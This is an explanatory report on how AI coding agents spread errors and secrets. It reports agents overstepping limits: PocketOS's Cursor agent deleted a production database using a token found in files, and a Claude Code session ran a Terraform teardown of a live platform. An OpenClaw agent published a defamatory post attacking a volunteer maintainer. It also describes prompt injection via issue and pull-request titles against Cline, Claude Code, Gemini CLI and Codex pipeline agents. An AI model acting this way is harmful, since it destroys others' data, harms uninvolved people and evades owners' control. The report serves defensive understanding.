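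TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes an earlier scan that did look for live credentials. In April 2026, the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the same settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of these files, spread over 30 packages, contained live credentials. That is about one in 13, a much higher rate than Apiiro's, even though Lakera's standard was stricter. People who publish packages may use Claude Code more heavily than the average GitHub user. Their mistake also spreads the file further, because everyone who installs the package receives it.

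On November 2, every current file on GitHub in which Apiiro had found a secret was still on its project's main branch, and half of the repositories had been exposing theirs for at least 217 days. Another 734 secrets survived only in old versions of the file, usually because an owner had deleted the file without clearing its history. The same secrets as in the originals also appeared in 211 forks, which are copies of a repository under other accounts. An owner can't erase someone else's fork, so Apiiro advises replacing every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up.

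Apiiro and Anthropic disagree about how the files were committed. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as a co-author had changed the file, and Apiiro infers that Claude often commits it without help. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who said the cases arose when "the files were manually created and checked in."

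Cherny's explanation doesn't fit Apiiro's evidence very well. Apiiro reproduced the storage of secrets with two recent models, so a password can end up in the file without the user creating it by hand. But a co-author line shows only that Claude helped make a commit, and a developer may have told it to include every file in the folder. Apiiro found no such sign of Claude in the other half of the repositories. Both routes are probably common, and the harm to the owner of the medical database is the same either way.

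A user warned Anthropic about the problem in a bug report in August 2025, and later reports said that Claude Code sometimes failed to add the file to any ignore list. According to TechSpot, all the reports closed automatically after 60 days without activity, although nobody had fixed the problem. Scanning for secrets would have caught most of the leaks, but two widely used scanners both missed 215 of them.

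A better model wouldn't necessarily solve this, since Claude Code itself writes the command into the file. KIberblick reports that of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code stores the full command by default, so the flaw looks specific to one product and fairly easy to fix. Other agent settings also leak secrets. SC Media reports that GitGuardian found more than 24,000 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Counts like this don't show whether people who work with AI leak secrets at a higher rate than other developers.

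Cherny recommended auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic now uses by default in place of most permission requests. With fewer requests to approve, users should save fewer commands. Another person in the discussion pointed out that a command containing a password can still end up in the settings files under auto mode. Cherny agreed and said the team was considering improvements. Changing the default also doesn't remove passwords already in people's files.

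### Applications that start out public

Some private material becomes public because an AI tool puts everything it builds online. A person who asks for an expense tracker or a customer list usually wants to see it running, so the tool puts the application on a web server and provides an address. If the address works without a login, the application is public as soon as it goes online. Search engines and automated scanners constantly look for new addresses, so strangers can find the application even though its owner may still think of it as a draft because they haven't shared the address.

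The security company Red Access counted 380,000 publicly accessible assets of this kind and found sensitive corporate data in about 5,000 of them, or about 1.3%. Most people who accepted the default therefore probably published nothing that mattered. A tool's maker can easily defend the default, since a login page would inconvenience many people who only wanted to show a friend a recipe site. But a user can also build dozens of harmless applications, conclude that the default is safe, and then build one that contains their employer's customer list.

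A public default is harder to catch than a bad decision by an agent. In the PixelLeak cases, a log would include the creation of a second repository, an unusual step that a careful reviewer could ask about. An application that goes online in the usual way leaves no such step. The agent may have correctly built what the user asked for, and the user may have entered the sensitive data themselves a month later.

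A public website can also expose the database behind it by accident. This happened at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and became popular with OpenClaw users. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. Wiz, which also investigated the Nx attack, found that Moltbook's database lacked the rules that should have limited what each visitor could read. Anyone could retrieve about 1.5 million of the agents' login tokens, some 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, some of which contained keys for other services.

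Visitors could change the database as well as read it, so an outsider could have rewritten posts or posted as any agent on the site. Many of the agents reading those posts had access to their owners' email and files, so a post could have served as a prompt injection against thousands of people at once. Moltbook's developers closed the hole within hours of hearing from Wiz. The people most exposed were the agents' owners, who had no practical way to check the site's code. They had decided to trust their own agents with their accounts, and by connecting those agents to Moltbook they also came to depend on how carefully somebody else's AI had set up the site's database.

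### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Publishing can also hurt someone even when it reveals no secrets. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library slightly faster (Willison, 2026). The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh closed the request. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the project had reserved that work for human contributors.

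The agent responded with a blog post about Shambaugh, which it published on its own website on February 11 and linked under the closed request. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and of keeping others out of open-source software. By Shambaugh's account, the agent had looked through his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh, a volunteer, had spent a few minutes on a routine decision. The post attacking his character was now public and used his full name, so an employer or a stranger could find it.

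The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reported their account in a post that Longterm Wiki archived. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to find out whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. They said they hadn't told it to attack Shambaugh and hadn't read the agent's post before it went up. They didn't explain why they left the agent running for another six days.

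Nobody has been able to check all of this, and an anonymous operator has an obvious reason to play down their part. If the operator asked for the post, this is a fairly ordinary case of harassment, except that an agent wrote the text. If they didn't, an unsupervised agent responded to a rejected contribution with a public attack. Either way, the operator had given the agent a website and the ability to publish there without anyone reading the text first.

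The operator had been careful in other respects. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so that it couldn't leak their personal data. They also switched between models from several companies, which meant that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The isolation and separate accounts were sensible, and close to what security researchers recommend for OpenClaw, but they didn't protect the people the agent dealt with. Switching models made it less likely that anyone else would notice a problem. By the operator's own standards the deployment was probably low-stakes, since they had little to lose if it went wrong.

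Other people's use of AI then made things worse. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written, including a warning that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record." His blog blocks AI programs from reading it. He guesses that the journalists asked a chatbot for quotations, or for a whole article, and that it made up plausible quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

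A correction helps only the readers who see it, and the operator couldn't have recalled the original post from everyone who had already read or copied it. Shambaugh couldn't have protected himself by changing a password either, because the agent had used a free GitHub account, a website and public information about him. For the same reason, tighter limits on what the agent could read from its operator's files wouldn't have helped him.

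## How does a stored credential carry an error to other people's data?

Unlike the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, an agent that copies or changes private records usually needs a credential, and it can often reach several. When a program sends a request with a token, the service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the action. It doesn't check what the owner created the token for, and it usually can't tell whether the request comes from the owner, the owner's agent or a thief.

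A service lets a credential do anything within its scope, but people tend to think of the credential by its purpose, which may exist only in their memory. The booking site's developer might save one key "for the calendar" and another "for sending receipts", and expect each to do only that. If the calendar key can also delete customer accounts, anyone who finds it can delete them, including an agent looking for a way to finish its task.

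In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS used a credential for a purpose its owner never intended. Later that year, Together AI disclosed that an agent had published one of its credentials, which an outsider then used. At Vercel, an attacker who compromised an employee's AI tool reached customers' secrets without any agent making a mistake.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

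The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. Mistakes there should be harmless, so it's reasonable to let an agent work with little supervision. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software. The volume held live customer data, so working in staging didn't protect the live product.

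The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one elsewhere in the company's files. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to its services, but it allowed every operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting live data. Crane says that nobody at the company knew the token could do more than manage domains, and that Railway gave no warning when they created it. He says they would never have stored it if they had known.

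Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. Programming interfaces often don't ask, because they are meant for programs that run with nobody watching. Websites often make people type a database's name before deleting it, so it's easy to assume, wrongly, that every destructive request requires a similar step.

Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so the agent deleted both with one request. Backups stored this way protect against a bad edit or a corrupted file, but not against deletion of the volume. PocketOS's most recent separate copy was three months old. Railway's documentation disclosed where the backups were stored, so PocketOS could have known this beforehand.

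The whole deletion took nine seconds. Nobody could have cancelled the token in that time, even if they had been watching.

### The agent's explanation

Crane later asked the agent to explain, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also listed rules it had broken. Many news reports called this a confession, and it reads like one.

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by continuing from the text in its context. When the agent was asked why the deletion had happened, its context included that question and the record of the deletion. It was likely to admit carelessness whether or not it had made anything like a guess beforehand, so the admission is poor evidence of why it acted. The Verge also advises caution about details that the chatbot reported about itself, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent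 “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*.

Parts of the text can be checked. Railway's records could show which token the agent used and when, and anyone with Cursor's instructions could compare them with the rules the agent listed. According to heise online, the rule the agent cited prohibited destructive Git commands. Deleting a volume at Railway isn't a Git command, so the agent may have confessed to breaking a rule that didn't literally cover what it had done. Better wording might have helped, but the token would have worked whatever the agent's instructions were.

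### The car-rental companies

PocketOS's customers lost the use of the software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and that some clients effectively had to stop operating. Crane says some had subscribed for five years and couldn't run their businesses without PocketOS.

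At first, the rental companies had to work from the three-month-old backup. PocketOS tried to fill in the missing data from emails, calendars and the records of Stripe, a payment company. With such gaps, a rental company may know that someone paid for a car without knowing which car or for which day. These companies had chosen PocketOS, but they had no say in its choice of coding agent and no way of knowing that the token existed. The drivers who had booked cars with them had no say in the choice of PocketOS either.

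*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the data was recovered. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with helping to restore it within an hour of joining the public discussion. The deletion was reversible, but only by Railway, and PocketOS spent the first part of the crisis believing the loss was permanent. Crane's post had millions of views by the end of the week, and a small company with the same problem but no audience might have waited longer.

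Crane blamed both the agent and the host. He accused the AI industry of marketing safety faster than it delivers it, and pointed to other Cursor users who had lost data. He criticized Railway for the token's unlimited scope, the lack of a confirmation step and the location of the backups. Railway later changed how deletion works, adding a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The change supports at least part of Crane's complaint, since a delay would have given someone time to stop this deletion.

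PocketOS also made mistakes by leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it and keeping no recent copy of its customers' data outside Railway. By Crane's account, nobody decided to give the agent access to production, although the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to such a decision. Someone stored a token for a minor job, and later someone started an agent that could read the file. Each step looked reasonable on its own, so neither would have prompted anyone to ask whether an agent should be able to delete the live database.

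### Together AI

At PocketOS, the credential never left the company. Together AI lost control of one when a coding agent put it in a public repository.

Together AI provides inference: it runs models on its own servers for customers who send it prompts. On November 21, 2026, the company disclosed in *Security event* an incident involving some of the prompts that customers had sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes the incident in detail.

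The chain began with stored prompts. Together AI had kept samples of requests to three models, mostly from June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14, and says it had authorization to collect them for software testing. The samples were still in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, though a customer might expect the company to discard a prompt once the model has read it.

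A coding agent working on xorl, one of Together AI's public GitHub projects, committed a credential that opened the private repository where the prompt samples were stored. The samples stayed in that repository, which was still marked private, but anyone who noticed the commit could now download them. The prompts' privacy had depended on every person and program that handled the credential, including an agent that routinely published code.

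Together AI's automatic scanner detected the credential, and the company reverted the commit. Both safeguards worked as intended, but an outsider had already copied the key and used it to download the samples. Reverting a commit doesn't cancel an exposed key or recover data already downloaded with it.

One key had exposed a collection of prompts, some of which contained keys to other services. The outsider then searched the prompts for other people's credentials and tested whether they worked. When Together AI disclosed the incident, it was still reviewing whether any of those keys were real.

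This second step means a single commit can expose data about people with no connection to the company. As an invented example, suppose that a provider has stored 20,000 prompts, that one in 200 contains a working database password, and that each database holds records about 500 people. A thief who downloads the collection gets 100 passwords and possible access to the records of 50,000 people. Exposure on this scale doesn't require any individual customer to be unusually careless.

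People who use agents may send a password without knowing it, because they never pasted it anywhere themselves. When the booking site's agent opens a settings file to find out how the tests connect to the database, the file's contents, including the client's password, go to the model in the next prompt. If the model runs on another company's servers, the password is then on those servers too, at least briefly.

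Together AI says it has no reason to believe the outsider passed the data on. It also says it understands the samples have been deleted, though a company can't easily confirm what a stranger has kept. Together AI hired outside investigators, involved the police and promised to contact affected customers. It also began checking every proposed code change for credentials, revised its rules for coding agents, and moved toward credentials that grant less access or expire sooner.

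### Dragos's decoys

Five of the credentials that the outsider tested were decoys that the security company Dragos had planted in prompts as an experiment. According to *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained a unique web link and fake credentials, known as canaries.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes decoys that included real keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys opened only empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. Dragos put each key in exactly one prompt, so anyone who used a key must have got it from that prompt. Dragos could then look up which service had received the prompt, for which model and with which privacy settings.

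Dragos found evidence of theft at three inference providers, none of which knew about it before Dragos told them. Dragos hasn't named the three or confirmed that Together AI is one of them, but it probably is. The link comes from Together AI's own disclosure, which identified the five decoys. The dates also fit fairly well, since Dragos traced the earliest theft to mid-July and most of Together AI's samples came from the weeks up to July 14.

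The provider could be unaware of a theft even though its scanner had caught the leaked key, because the scanner showed only that the key was briefly public, not whether anyone had used it. A company that considers the matter closed once the commit is reverted may never check who downloaded what. In this case, the decoys supplied the evidence that someone had used the key.

In the largest theft, in late October, an attacker took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods. The attacker stole every request from those periods. Some keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. Attackers tested some keys within hours and made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They also tried to create new users on the accounts, which could have let them keep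 access after the owner cancelled the original key.

The experiment can't rule out a leak, because a thief who reads a prompt and ignores the key leaves no trace in Dragos's records. Three is therefore a minimum. The figures also can't be used to estimate what share of ordinary prompts attackers steal, because Dragos chose where and when to send its own. Dragos sells security services and has an interest in the subject, but it doesn't have to rely on its own judgment that a prompt leaked, because someone used a key that existed only in that prompt.

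### Everyone who handles a prompt

Some secrets reached outsiders without a break-in. A customer may send a prompt through a router, a service that forwards it to one of many providers, and that provider may forward it again. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes between customers and models. Several hundred went through a system that nobody could identify, and every company along a route could see the whole prompt and the response.

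One marketplace routed requests to the cheapest seller, and some sellers recorded what customers sent. KBY Technologies describes someone on a home internet connection in France who took passwords from two of Dragos's prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. By choosing a cheaper route to a model, the customer had in effect given a stranger the same access as their own agent.

Many providers offer zero data retention, a setting that commits them not to store prompts after processing them. Dragos found stolen requests with this setting at two of the three breached providers. It reported that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Someone posted one link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and people opened it on six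 devices within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted the full link must have had a stored copy.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later explained similar behavior in its own systems. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked for zero retention, and had automatically opened some of those links. It turned the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the recorded links, and said it had found no sign of prompts or responses reaching third parties in the requests it checked. Security monitoring is a legitimate purpose, but a link can itself be a credential if anyone who has it can open a private document.

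The router OpenRouter responded to Dragos's report by cutting off three providers. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it says it also removed 125 endpoints, each giving access to one model at one provider, from its list of endpoints eligible for zero retention. Some of those removals were precautionary. OpenRouter says the tests showed no breach of its own systems, and it notified customers who might be affected. It hasn't named the providers it cut off, and they may not be the three that Dragos found.

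A customer can ask OpenRouter to use only zero-retention endpoints, which reduces the number of copies that companies deliberately keep but doesn't stop an attacker from copying prompts as they arrive. Leaving passwords out of prompts prevents the attacker from getting them from the prompts, whichever route the prompts take.

### Vercel and Context.ai

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies, so its systems hold its customers' secrets. According to a bulletin that Vercel (2026) published in April and updated until October, an attacker got in through the compromise of Context.ai, another company's AI tool that a Vercel employee used. There is no sign that an agent did anything wrong.

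Context.ai connected to users' Google work accounts through an OAuth grant. Such a grant stays active after the user approves it, so someone who takes over the tool may get the same access without a password. The Vercel employee who gave Context.ai some access to a work account was, in practice, also trusting whoever controlled Context.ai's systems from then on.

Vercel doesn't say how much access the employee had granted, but the attacker used it to take over the employee's Google account and then reach their Vercel account. The attacker thus got into a company that hosts other people's software through a tool one employee had adopted for their own work.

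The attacker then got into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted environment variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Marking a variable as sensitive prevents anyone from reading its value later. Vercel calls unmarked variables "non-sensitive", but it advised customers to treat any API keys, tokens, database credentials and signing keys among them as exposed. The label referred to how Vercel stored a value, but a customer could easily have taken it as a judgment about how much damage the value could do.

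If the booking site had been on Vercel, the client's database password could have been among those variables. Even if the developer had run no agents, or had run one with perfect care, a tool that a stranger used at another company would still have put the password at risk. Context.ai was a small company, but Vercel said the wider compromise might affect hundreds of Context.ai users across many organizations.

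Vercel at first identified compromised accounts belonging to what it called a limited subset of customers, then found a small number more. It also found some accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the incident. Vercel confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket that the attacker hadn't tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. It closed the incident on October 16, almost six months after the first notice.

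The Vercel breach began with something plenty of people do, which is connect a new AI tool to their work email to see whether it is any good. Getting from one employee's account to customers' variables probably took skill, and Vercel described the attacker as highly sophisticated.

### Who could have revoked the credentials

Revoking a credential means cancelling it at the service that issued it, so that every copy stops working. The three cases involve five sets of credentials, and the person a credential could harm was often unable to revoke it.

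| Credential | Who held it | Who suffered or was at risk | Who could have revoked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's domain token | PocketOS, and any agent that could read the file | Car-rental companies and their customers | PocketOS |
| Key to Together AI's stored prompts | Together AI, then an outsider | Customers who had sent the prompts | Together AI |
| Secrets inside those prompts | The customers, Together AI, then the outsider | The customers and people in their records | The customers |
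| OAuth grant to Context.ai | Context.ai, then an attacker | Vercel and its customers | The employee or Vercel |
| Secrets in Vercel's environment variables | The customers, Vercel, then the attacker | The customers and people in their records | The customers |

PocketOS could have revoked its token at any time before the deletion, but saw no reason to because it believed the token could only manage domains. The rental companies had good reason to want the token revoked, but they didn't know about it and had no authority over it. Vercel's customers were in the same position with the grant to Context.ai. In both cases, the people who could have removed the credential thought it was harmless, and they would have had to check its actual scope to learn otherwise.

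The customers of Together AI and Vercel were in a better position because they could replace their own keys. But they first had to learn that someone might have copied the keys. Together AI published its notice 130 days after the last of the four main dates on which it collected prompts, and some leaked credentials keep working for much longer than that. Customers also had to know which secrets they had sent. They may remember typing a password into a chat, but they probably won't remember their agent reading a settings file during a long session.

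Vercel warned customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, would leave the stolen secrets working, because other services had issued them. To replace the key, the booking site's developer would have to change the password at the database and then update every program that uses it. If they miss one, the client's site stops working, so it is very tempting to put the job off.

Revoking a credential also protects only against future use. Together AI would have shut out its intruder if it had revoked the credential before the download, and revoking the keys stolen from Vercel would have made them useless to anyone who hadn't yet tried them. At PocketOS, revoking the token could have helped only before the agent found it. People whose names and phone numbers are in these databases have no credential to revoke. They depend on the business that holds their data, which may itself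 be waiting for a hosting company or an AI provider to tell it that something has gone wrong.

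## How do errors pass through build and deployment pipelines?

At PocketOS, the agent had to find a powerful credential in a file before it could delete anything. A pipeline receives powerful credentials whenever it releases software, because nobody is there to log in. If an error or a stranger's instructions reach the release step, the pipeline can send the result to everyone who uses the software.

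### From a proposed change to a release

Suppose the booking site's developer also publishes the site's calendar as a free package, with a public repository on GitHub. A stranger finds a bug and proposes a fix in a pull request. GitHub starts a temporary computer, called a runner, which downloads the project with the proposed change and runs the tests. If they pass and the developer accepts the change, another run builds the package by turning the source files into the form people install. A final run publishes it to npm. For a website, the final run would replace the live version instead.

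Each step relies on the one before it. The publishing step sends out whatever the build produced, and users' computers install whatever npm offers under the package's name. This works well most of the time because the steps run the same way every time and nobody can forget one. But an error the tests weren't written to catch reaches users as quickly as a fix does.

Publishing a package to npm requires a token, and updating a live site requires a key for the hosting company's service. Developers often give these credentials to the pipeline and few people, so that someone who contributes code can't also release it. The pipeline can therefore do things that most people who send it text can't. On a public repository, anyone with a free GitHub account can usually send the pipeline text by proposing a change or opening an issue (a bug report or feature request).

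Without an agent, a GitHub issue is mainly something for people to read, and GitHub by default withholds secrets when it tests a change that a stranger proposes from their own copy of a project. An agent in the pipeline weakens both protections because it may act on what it reads and needs at least a key to its model. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* explains that most agent integrations therefore use a different trigger, which gives the runner secrets.

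In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University showed that they could get Anthropic's security review agent to post its own API key as a comment by putting an instruction in the title of a pull request. The same method worked on agents from Google and GitHub.

### DataTalks.Club

A deployment can also go badly wrong without an attacker. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes it as a community of more than 100,000 learners. On February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a different website when the agent deleted the live platform where his students submitted coursework. He described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

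Grigorev manages his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file. Before changing anything, it can produce a plan that lists what it would create or delete, so a person can check the change before it goes live, as with a pull request. Grigorev let the agent both produce the plan and carry it out. He had no separate release pipeline for this work, so the agent was doing a pipeline's job from his computer.

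Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the course platform and started creating everything again. Grigorev noticed that the list of new resources was too long, stopped the agent, and asked it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice the agent replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. The agent then proposed having Terraform remove everything it had created, saying this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates separately. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop the agent.

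The command would have been a reasonable way to clean up if the state file had listed only duplicates. But Terraform acts on whichever state file is in place, and Grigorev's access to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, let it delete everything the old file listed, even though nobody had stolen a credential or planted any text.

Students couldn't use the platform for about a day. The deletion removed its automatic backups and its database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from every course, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and the support staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see in his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

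The students got their work back only because AWS still had that copy. While he waited, Grigorev started planning how students in the final modules of the current course could continue without their records. He wrote that the loss would have been permanent for older courses.

Fortune (2026) says the root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake explains the duplicates, but Grigorev caught it within minutes. The deletion happened during the cleanup, when he thought the agent was only removing things that shouldn't have been there. He blamed himself for letting an agent run the commands, which "removed the last safety layer", and for relying on backups he hadn't fully tested. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

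### Amazon Q Developer

In July 2025, a hacker used the release process of Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, to send it instructions. The Information reports that the hacker found a way to upload malicious code telling the assistant to delete data from customers' computers. The code affected an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor.

Customers had good reason to trust an extension from Amazon. The hacker didn't need to steal their passwords, because the assistant already had whatever access each customer had given it. AWS said that no customers lost data. According to 404 Media, which broke the story, the hacker wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem. AWS fixed the extension but was slow to publish an advisory, and until then customers didn't know to check their computers.

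### Cline

Seven months later, an unauthorized release reached users of Cline, an open-source coding agent that people install as an editor extension or command-line program. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers had set up another agent, running on Claude, to sort and answer new issues in their public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on the machine hosting it.

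The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness later that month and described it in *Clinejection*. The issue-handling job had limited permissions, and the only secret directly exposed to it was a key to Anthropic's models. But the issue-handling job shared a cache (files that later runs can reuse) with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who took control of the agent could leave altered files in the cache, and the nightly job, which held the tokens for publishing Cline, would load them.

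Each of these tokens could publish a version for all users, although it would have been natural to think they worked only for test versions. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, not to one product, and on npm Cline used the same package for test and ordinary releases. PocketOS had made a similar mistake about what its domain token could do.

Khan reported the problem to Cline on January 1 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up three times over the next five weeks but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the issue-handling job the same day. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable".

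By then somebody had probably stolen the tokens. Khan had noticed odd failures in the nightly releases between January 31 and February 3, of a kind that his publicly available testing tool can leave behind. On February 10 an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. He passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens, checked every release since December 21, and found no unauthorized ones.

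The check was apparently accurate, but Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. On February 17, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, an unknown person used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline published a replacement at 11:23 and, at 11:30, marked the unauthorized version as one to avoid. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but only in its own pipeline, so someone with the token could bypass that rule by publishing directly to npm.

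Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an unknown actor exploiting the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had removed the vulnerable job by then, but the attacker needed only a token that still worked. Another investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material on GitHub and used it before he published his findings. Khan's research may therefore have helped the attacker, though probably not through his disclosure.

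Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of the repository, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also includes his statement. How the attacker got the token is less certain. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* noted at the time that nobody had publicly confirmed the method, though Cline's later review traced the release to the issue-handling job.

### What the Cline release did

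Installing version 2.3.0 also installed OpenClaw. According to Cline's security advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, everything else in the package matched the previous version. The security company StepSecurity estimated about 4,000 downloads over the eight hours, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

Cline's command-line program is normally downloaded around 90,000 times a week, or about 4,300 times every eight hours. The unauthorized release therefore seems to have spread at about the usual rate, through ordinary installs and updates. Some downloads probably came from automated systems, so the number of developers affected may be well below 4,000.

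Cline stresses that the release contained no malicious code and that Cline's editor extensions were never affected. Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, also considered the overall impact low. He told The Hacker News (2026) that the release installed OpenClaw but didn't start its gateway, so the new agent wasn't running. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* disagrees with the low rating and treats the breach as extremely severe.

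The disagreement is mostly about whether to rate the harm that occurred or the harm that was possible. For most people who installed the release, the main effect was an unwanted program on their computer. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords, as the Nx attackers did. The anonymous emailer also claimed to have a token for one of the extension stores. Cline's extension had over five million installations, so many more people would have been at risk if Cline had missed that token instead of the npm one.

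Cline has since added support for publishing to npm through a connection that verifies the pipeline's identity, which removes the need for a stored token. Plate pointed out that maintainers also have to disable publishing with stored tokens. Otherwise, a stolen one still works.

### Default settings from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Cline had given its agent very broad permissions, but other projects were vulnerable too. The security company Aikido had already described the same pattern in their pipelines, and researchers found related weaknesses in repositories belonging to the companies that make the agents.

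In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported a flaw in the component that Anthropic provides for running Claude Code in GitHub pipelines. In one mode, the component didn't check whether the account that started the agent belonged to a person, so an outsider could get text to the agent. Anthropic was using the component to sort issues in its own repositories.

Anthropic's own repository for the component was among those at risk. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* explains that an agent that trusted an issue's text could have exposed credentials that led to full write access to that repository. An attacker could then have altered the component, and thousands of projects that download it could have received the altered version. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days and added further protections through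 the spring. RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in his own test repositories. The Hacker News (2026) reported no public sign that anyone had used it on a real target, although attackers had exploited some variants.

Microsoft (2026) also found that Anthropic's component could expose a pipeline's secrets when the agent processed text from outsiders.

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from three vendors and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent against its vendor's own repository with the default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a user's configuration. In all three, one part of the product marked something as safe, and a later part used it with more power than the first part had allowed for. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill,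 2026) gives the vendors' responses in more detail.

| Agent | What the product wrongly trusted | What an attacker could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Commands that it had classed as harmless or as only reading data | Run code and take GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Several patches, as Meged found three flaws in succession |
| Google's Gemini CLI | A separation between the agent's commands and the pipeline's secrets | Take credentials and possibly alter software that others install | Changed what the agent trusts when it runs with nobody present |
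| OpenAI's Codex | An instructions file that an earlier stage of the work could edit | Control a later stage that had more access | Split the work into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted |

Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. The Claude Code flaws show how hard it can be to decide which commands are safe. Even a command that only reads a web page can send information to whoever runs the site, as part of the request for the page.

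Meged examined three prominent products, so the results can't show how common such flaws are in ordinary projects. But the vendors shipped similar default settings to their users, and Underhill reports that organizations running these agents in their own pipelines could have the same weaknesses. If one of those pipelines releases a popular package, everyone who installs it is also at risk.

Default settings matter especially for someone who maintains a small project alone. If the booking site's developer wanted an agent to answer questions about the calendar package, they would probably start with the vendor's example and change as little as possible. They would then, as Meged put it, "inherit every assumption that the developer made".

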